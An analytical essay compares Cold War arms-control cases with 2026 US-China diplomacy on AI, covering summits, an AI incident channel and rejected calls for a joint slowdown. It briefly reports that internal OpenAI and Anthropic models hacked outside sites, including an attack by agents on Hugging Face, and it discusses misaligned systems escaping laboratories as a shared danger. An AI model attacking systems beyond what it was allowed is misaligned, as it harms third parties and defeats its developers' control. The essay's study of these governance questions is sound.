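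A United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so the plan had no chance of being adopted.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his. Washington also wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, since most American troops were going home. Zaidi and Dafoe add that better diplomacy could not have solved the problem of inspections. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed so much about the Soviet Union that Stalin would have considered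 them a threat to its survival.

American officials were also not worried enough about an arms race. Many believed that Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon, and guesses about when the Soviets would have a bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

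### Why states came to live with the danger

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Matthew Rendall (2026) asks why governments never treated the bomb as a danger to all humanity. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people that a threat to everyone calls for extraordinary measures. Rendall, who also led the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, gives two reasons in his summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

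The first is timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened human survival. Leading scientists called for international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, both countries had organised their defence around nuclear weapons, which made them difficult to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

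Rendall's second reason is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 percent, but over a century the risk is about 63 percent. Each generation enjoys the years of peace and passes most of the danger on to the next. Rendall doubts that many people reason so selfishly. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought of it as a distant prospect or one they could do nothing about.

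Nathan Sears, whose work Rendall builds on, put more weight on rival governments' tendency to treat such threats as matters of national defence. According to a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, his cases included the atomic talks of the 1940s and the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The two explanations are compatible, but Rendall's also explains why nuclear weapons survived the end of the Cold War, when the rivalry had eased.

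Rendall thinks the same thing could happen with AI. He argues that alignment may be a long and messy process and that a solution might not last. The risk in any one year could then look small enough to accept, however large it became over decades. Many people instead treat superintelligence as a danger to get through once, after which an aligned system would keep everyone safe. Rendall's argument is weaker if AI develops very quickly, because the same leaders who took the risk would have to live with the result.

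### What the superpowers could agree on

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between President John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had some of his read out on the radio to save time. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the "hotline". Neither had to give up any weapons, and both could check that the line worked by sending test messages. During the 1967 Middle East war, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the scene.

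Fallout led to a more substantial agreement. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Scientists in St Louis later collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body takes up in place of calcium, and found that the amount rose with the testing. Winds carried fallout around the hemisphere, so American and Soviet children absorbed it from both countries' tests.

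The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such explosions from its own territory, ships and aircraft. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

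Fallout declined sharply after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, although France and China did not sign it and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The arms race continued. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades. Besides reducing fallout, Kennedy hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. The treaty shows that two rivals can reduce a harmful side effect of a weapon without giving up the weapon itself.

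The electronic locks that Allison and Rendall and colleagues cite came from the same period. Kennedy's government wanted them for American weapons in Europe, to guard against an ally seizing one or, in words the National Security Archive quotes, "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a public speech, hoping the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. The United States gave up a little secrecy and had no way to check what the Soviets did with the information.

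It is easier to tell a rival that a safety device is useful than to help the rival build it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, studies American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technology required more trust between the two countries, because technical help can reveal how a country's own weapons work. The same difficulty could arise with AI. A company can publish a general method for training safer models, but it may have to reveal commercial or military secrets to help a rival fix a particular model.

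In September 1971, the superpowers agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each promised to tell the other at once about an accident that might be mistaken for an attack, and to give notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its borders in the other's direction. Nobody inspected the safeguards, so compliance depended mostly on self-interest, which was not always a reason to be open. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming. The Soviet government kept the false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

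The agreement on incidents at sea, signed in May 1972, dealt with a more ordinary danger. American and Soviet warships had been following, harassing and occasionally hitting each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The navies agreed to keep a safe distance, use common signals and stop aiming guns at each other in mock attacks. Neither had to give up any ships. Each crew could see whether the other was keeping the rules, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

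### A war that would punish the attacker

Research on nuclear winter gave leaders a reason to fear their own weapons. In a paper published in the journal Science in December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from cities set on fire in a nuclear war would rise high into the atmosphere, block the sun for weeks or months and cool the land below. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures inland fell far below freezing. Even a much smaller attack could have severe effects if it burned enough cities, so an attacker might starve even if it destroyed every enemy missile.

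Nuclear winter is probably the closest nuclear parallel to losing control of AI, because the harm would reach the winner and countries that had taken no part. It was also a prediction from computer models that nobody could test. By 1986 other scientists, using a model that took better account of the oceans, expected much milder cooling. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but recent modeling studies have again found that a large nuclear war could ruin harvests around the world.

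Leaders on both sides knew about the research on nuclear winter. In February 1985, President Ronald Reagan told the New York Times that a single volcano had once left many countries without a summer, and asked what a whole nuclear war might do. But the Pentagon concluded in a report the next month that the findings strengthened the case for existing policy, including Reagan's missile defence plan. Governments could use the same evidence of a shared danger to argue for disarmament or for a new weapons programme.

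Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March, said in 2000 that American and Russian work on nuclear winter had been a strong incentive to act. In 1987, he and Reagan agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors watch. But he said this long after the agreement, and he had other reasons to want one. The Soviet economy was struggling, he wanted better relations with the West, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had shown what radiation could do. Nuclear winter may have helped to persuade him, but he already wanted to disarm, and there is little evidence that it would have persuaded a leader who didn't.

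### Germs and the ozone layer

A shared danger was not enough to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The danger was shared because a contagious germ might return to the country that released it. The United States had already abandoned its own programme in 1969. But the treaty had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague, as well as on diseases that do not spread from person to person.

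The programme endangered the Soviet Union itself. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the programme continued. The accident stayed local because anthrax does not spread between people, but it was a clear warning to the Soviet government that its laboratories were not safe.

Soviet leaders may have believed that vaccines and secrecy would protect them, and some suspected that the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, suspicion alone can make a state break its promise. The case also shows that a government can know a good deal about a shared danger and still value the weapon more than avoiding that danger.

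The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), had a far better result. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Wherever they are released, they damage the ozone layer, which shields the whole planet from ultraviolet light. Countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and later to end it. They report how much they produce and use, scientists measure the gases in the air, and members restrict trade with countries that stay out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. When measurements in the 2010s showed an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

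The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs, the refrigerants and other chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, were cheap to adopt. Industry could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits before the treaty was signed. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and that the country would gain more than $1 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if it acted alone. With those payoffs, a government does better to limit its own use, whatever other governments do. No country's security depended on having more CFCs than its rivals, so cutting them did not shift the balance of power.

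### What made agreement easier

| Case | What each side gave up | How others could check | The competition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing, as the talks failed | Intrusive control of mines and plants | Two growing arsenals |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Test messages | Unchanged |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | All but underground tests | Each side's own detectors | Testing moved underground |
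| Information on locks, from 1962 | A little secrecy | No check | Unchanged |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Some secrecy about accidents and launches | Mostly trust | Unchanged |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Harassing the other navy | Direct observation and yearly meetings | Fleets unaffected |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A whole class of weapons, on paper | No inspections | A secret Soviet programme |
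| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs | Reports and air measurements | Little military rivalry to begin with |

Rivals agreed most readily on accidents, communication and side effects. These agreements left each side about as strong as before, and violations were either easy to notice or did little damage. The agreements were useful, because a war started by mistake would have been as deadly as any other. But an agreement can be easy to reach because it leaves most of the danger in place. None of the four American-Soviet agreements from 1963 to 1972 in the table reduced the number of nuclear weapons.

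The superpowers eventually limited the weapons themselves. In 1972 they capped their long-range missile launchers, and the 1987 treaty and later ones brought large cuts. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. Hatz reports a similar argument by Benjamin Boudreaux about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux argues that the superpowers could accept it because each could by then destroy the other and neither wanted more nuclear states. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Soviet Union had proposed something very similar in 1947, but the United States was then the only country with the bomb.

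Ferguson nevertheless thinks China should want an agreement on AI now, because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. The Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union was further behind in 1946 than China is today and saw American proposals as a way to keep it behind. Boudreaux concludes that a plan which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. Ferguson's argument would be stronger if the United States offered to restrain itself too, as he urges.

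### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the weapons they agreed to limit in nuclear treaties, but companies own most advanced AI, so Washington would have to control its own industry before it could keep a promise to Beijing. Companies are not always an obstacle, as DuPont showed, but DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, and an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, prefer practical rules for each sector to an approach modelled on nuclear arms control. Such rules are better suited to ordinary uses of AI than to a system that escapes from a laboratory.

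AI progress is also harder to detect than nuclear progress. The United States knew about the first Soviet bomb within a month, because a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris in the air. A training run leaves none, and a company can keep its best model to itself. Nuclear progress could be hidden too, though, and before that test nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how close its scientists were. Small underground tests can still cause disputes. The United States has accused China of carrying one out in 2020, but The Loop reports that the international body that monitors testing found no supporting evidence. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a nuclear-style system might suit dangerous AI if it needs substantial resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. The largest data centres fit that description for now.

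Nuclear diplomacy also followed events that people could see. Hiroshima came before the Baruch Plan, the 1954 test before the test ban, and the Cuban crisis before the hotline. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect its accident risks to seem subtle, theoretical or even fantastic. Rendall and colleagues warn that people might stop worrying once AI seemed aligned, as they did after decades without a nuclear war. A serious but survivable AI accident might lead governments to negotiate, but if the nuclear record is a guide, they would first agree to report accidents and test more carefully, and would keep building AI.

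Two other differences make restraint harder with AI. Like Allison and Schmidt, Zaidi and Dafoe see no sign that the AI competition will level off, as the nuclear one did. Nuclear weapons also had little economic use, so limiting them did not slow any country's growth. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers are less opposed to each other than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, and better informed about each other.

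The test ban worked because governments could reduce fallout without giving up the bomb, by testing underground. Some dangers from AI may also be reducible without giving up the capability. Two rivals could agree to test hacking agents only on sealed networks, or to warn each other when a system escapes, without either losing much of its advantage. But if the main danger comes from the capability itself, there may be no equivalent of testing underground, and the United States and China would have to attempt the kind of agreement that failed in 1946.

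## Do the United States and China act as if the danger were shared?

The two governments' statements about AI are weak evidence of what they believe. A government can warn of catastrophe without giving anything up, and one that meant to race might do so just to make its rival cautious. Stronger evidence would be the two countries exchanging information that made each other's systems safer, or giving up some speed or advantage to reduce the danger.

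A government that worries about AI may still refuse to slow down because its rival is racing. Whether it exchanges safety information with that rival is a fairer test of whether it thinks the danger is shared. In the two-state game, governments that feared a shared danger had reason to help each other avoid it, even if neither would slow down.

### Statements and plans in 2024 and 2025

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed a shared danger, because a launch ordered by a faulty AI system would be a disaster for both countries. But they gave up very little, since the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022 and neither side gained any means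 of checking on the other. Just over two weeks later, Biden's government restricted sales to China of the advanced memory chips that AI processors need.

In July 2025 each government published a plan. The American AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, the plan dismissed attempts at international governance as "anti-American" obstructions to the pursuit of AGI. The plan also proposed testing powerful models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and funding research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But it treated this as work for the United States and proposed no exchange of results with China.

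China released its plan three days later at a conference in Shanghai. In it, China urged countries to assess the risks of AI and share information about threats, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. In its stated policy, China offered more exchange of information than the United States did, but it offered no limit on its own AI development, and the plan also promoted more computing infrastructure and wider use of AI.

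Beijing also had something to gain from the offer. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected China's influence in international organisations to grow while Washington dismissed global governance, although those organisations might matter less. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* treats the Chinese plan as a challenge to Washington to take part or look obstructive. The offer could therefore have come from fear of AI or from a wish to embarrass Washington.

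### The Beijing summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The Greek newspaper To Vima wrote instead that the agreement to discuss safety protocols showed how fiercely the two powers were competing.

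Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. A government that suspects its rival of stealing its models will hesitate to tell that rival how the models fail.

Some Americans wanted the talks for reasons that had little to do with shared safety. The former officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) valued the talks because the United States could learn from them about China's advances, its vulnerabilities and the risks it faced. Officials would have sent a delegation whether they feared a loss of control over AI or wanted intelligence on a competitor, so the decision to talk is poor evidence for either motive.

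### The calls for a slowdown

Both governments had more to discuss that summer. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington. The companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Both accepted a short delay, and both said that developers should coordinate their pace.

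In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He resigned about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then repeated their calls for the United States and China to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought Trump and Xi could win a Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a letter on 12 September asking the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. He said they should at least agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

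Two days later both governments rejected the idea. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He promised that Amodei's letter would not stop American progress and called the fear that AI will take over a "hoax" in a phone call that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, played to an audience. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

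These refusals are more informative because the companies proposed that both countries slow down, rather than asking one to stop alone. In an assurance game, each side prefers that both slow down. A government that raced only because it feared its rival could have replied that it would slow down if the other did, but Trump and Guo rejected the warning itself.

The simplest explanation for Trump's refusal is that he believed in the prize but not the danger. China's refusal is harder to interpret. Forlini found that many people in China saw the slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and Amodei's letter gave them reason to, because he also wanted the United States to keep withholding advanced chips from China. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the letter "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose advantage was shrinking. A Chinese leader who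 took loss of control seriously might still have refused those terms, as Stalin's government refused a plan for controlling the atomic bomb that required the Soviet Union to make concessions first.

Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Chinese safety researchers also worry about losing control of AI, as well as about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thought that Xi wanted serious talks on the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two countries had not yet agreed on basic matters such as which models to test and how. That same week, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for more oversight of AI. His stated reason was that AI threatened the Communist Party's control, which is not a danger the United States shares.

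### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The two countries prepared for Xi's visit partly through trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams also discussed AI there. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

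Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the list's passage on AI. The Chinese list appeared in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

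| Point | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Does not appear |

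The passages are so alike that officials probably worked from a common draft and then disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. His administration uses the term for AI in general, including existing systems, so the American name for the dialogue is not evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

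In May the White House adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe the relationship. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) took this as a sign that Trump's team was reacting to Xi's framing. Both September texts use a slightly expanded version of the phrase, while Trump's term appears only in his own text.

The incident channel is the most promising part of the agreement, because a state would use it to admit its own failures. American companies have the most advanced models and had disclosed most of the summer's known incidents, so the United States might have more to report than China. But the agreement left out details the channel needs to be useful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report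 or what each side would have to tell the other. If only threats to national security counted, the United States could have left the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a private company, unreported. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement was more specific about what each superpower had to report.

The two governments also disagreed about what the dialogue might lead to. Kratsios wrote that talks with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi said during the visit that the technology must develop under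 human control, a more measured tone than Trump's, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America in the lead.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent came closer than any other American official to describing a shared danger. On 10 November, before Trump's next meeting with Xi, he told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

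An exchange of testing methods would be the best evidence so far that both governments see a common danger. Knowing how to detect a dangerous ability, or how to tell when a model has recognised a test, would help a rival avoid an accident without giving it a stronger model. Each government would also give up little by sharing these methods, so a refusal would be hard to excuse. But Bessent was describing an exchange he expected to happen, and it could consist of anything from published guidelines to the results of tests on unreleased models, of which only the latter would require much trust.

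Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a hug at the airport and much praise on both sides. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two governments might start with something easy in order to build trust.

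Afterwards Bessent announced an agreement on AI in warfare. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his television interview of 20 November, in which he described the agreement in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then spoke of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". Under the first version, a drone could not choose a target without a person's approval, and both armed forces would have to give up weapons they may want. Under the second, a general would have to approve an offensive, a decision that no government was likely to leave to a machine anyway.

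Either version goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Such a rule could help prevent the flash war that Brundage fears. It would do nothing about a misaligned system that escaped from a laboratory, because nobody would have decided to use that system in combat.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that the Chinese were ordering few while they tried to develop their own. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

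Chip restrictions cost American companies sales. The United States accepts that loss to slow China down, but it leaves its own laboratories free to go as fast as they can. Someone who feared losing control of AI might also support the restrictions, as Amodei does, believing that a slower rival gives the leader time to be careful. That defence would be more convincing if the US government had shown any intention of using the time for that. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the things that analysts think could strain the improvement in relations.

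### What the governments left unconstrained

Most of the dangers the two governments were willing to discuss come from third parties, accidents or mistakes about each other's intentions. Each country can reduce these dangers without slowing its AI development.

| Danger | What the governments did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state groups | Considered principles before the Washington summit, according to Chen | Neither September text mentions it |
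| AI incidents | Agreed to set up a channel | What counts and what each side must report |
| Misunderstanding | Set up the dialogue and promised an agreement on military crisis communication | How often officials will talk, and how frankly |
| Automated military decisions | Agreed to involve people, by Bessent's account | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
| Pace of development | Rejected a slowdown | Any limit at all |
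| Superintelligence | Put the word in the American name for the talks | Whether and how either country may build it |

A terrorist attack on the financial system would hurt both countries without strengthening either, so helping to prevent one does not change the balance of power. A limit on the pace of AI development would reduce a shared danger, but it might also lock in one country's lead or let the other catch up. The two governments have so far cooperated where safety and relative power do not conflict, which was also the usual pattern in the Cold War. This cooperation shows that they recognize shared danger to some degree, but not how much either would give up to reduce it.

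### Four ways to read the talks

Several commentators, including the columnist Thomas Friedman and Greminger and Wong, see a common danger drawing the two countries together. The best evidence for this is the incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods, since neither would make much sense if an accident in one country affected only that country. Others who stress the common danger are advising the governments rather than describing their behavior. Hyams wants safety to be a shared priority instead of a race for dominance, and the Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) urged the leaders to put the threat from advanced AI at the top of their agenda. The need for such advice suggests that the governments do not yet agree with it.

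Another view is that the two governments are managing a rivalry that neither expects to end. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and that future talks would limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he interprets the working-level and military talks as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Much of the record supports the view that the governments are managing a rivalry. The AI agreement came in a package with tariffs, coal and pandas, a Treasury secretary negotiated it, and its main instrument is meant to keep incidents from escalating. Military crisis communication would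 be just as useful to two countries that did not fear AI at all.

A third interpretation is that each side is seeking an advantage. The chip restrictions, the accusations of theft, Bessent's argument for a lead and the interest of former American officials in what the talks might reveal about China all support it. Chinese suspicion of the calls for a slowdown rests on the same view of American motives. The incident channel is harder to explain this way. A country that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to propose a system that might require it to report its own embarrassing failures first, unless it expected to disclose very little.

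That possibility supports the most sceptical reading, that the talks require no sacrifice and will change nothing. So do the undefined incidents and the rejection of any limit on speed. But an agreement that requires little of either side can still be useful, as the Cold War hotline was in 1967, and it is too early to know how either government will use this one. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote before the Washington summit that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss, which is roughly what happened.

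Rivalry management explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It allows for some belief in a common danger, because rivals who want to avoid a war over an AI accident must believe one could happen. But it doesn't require either leader to believe that an AI system could escape everyone's control, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that he didn't believe this.

Believing that the danger is shared might not be enough to change policy. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only when each side is confident the other is also constrained. The agreements of 2026 contain no such brakes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the United States has already asked the G20 not to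 govern AI.
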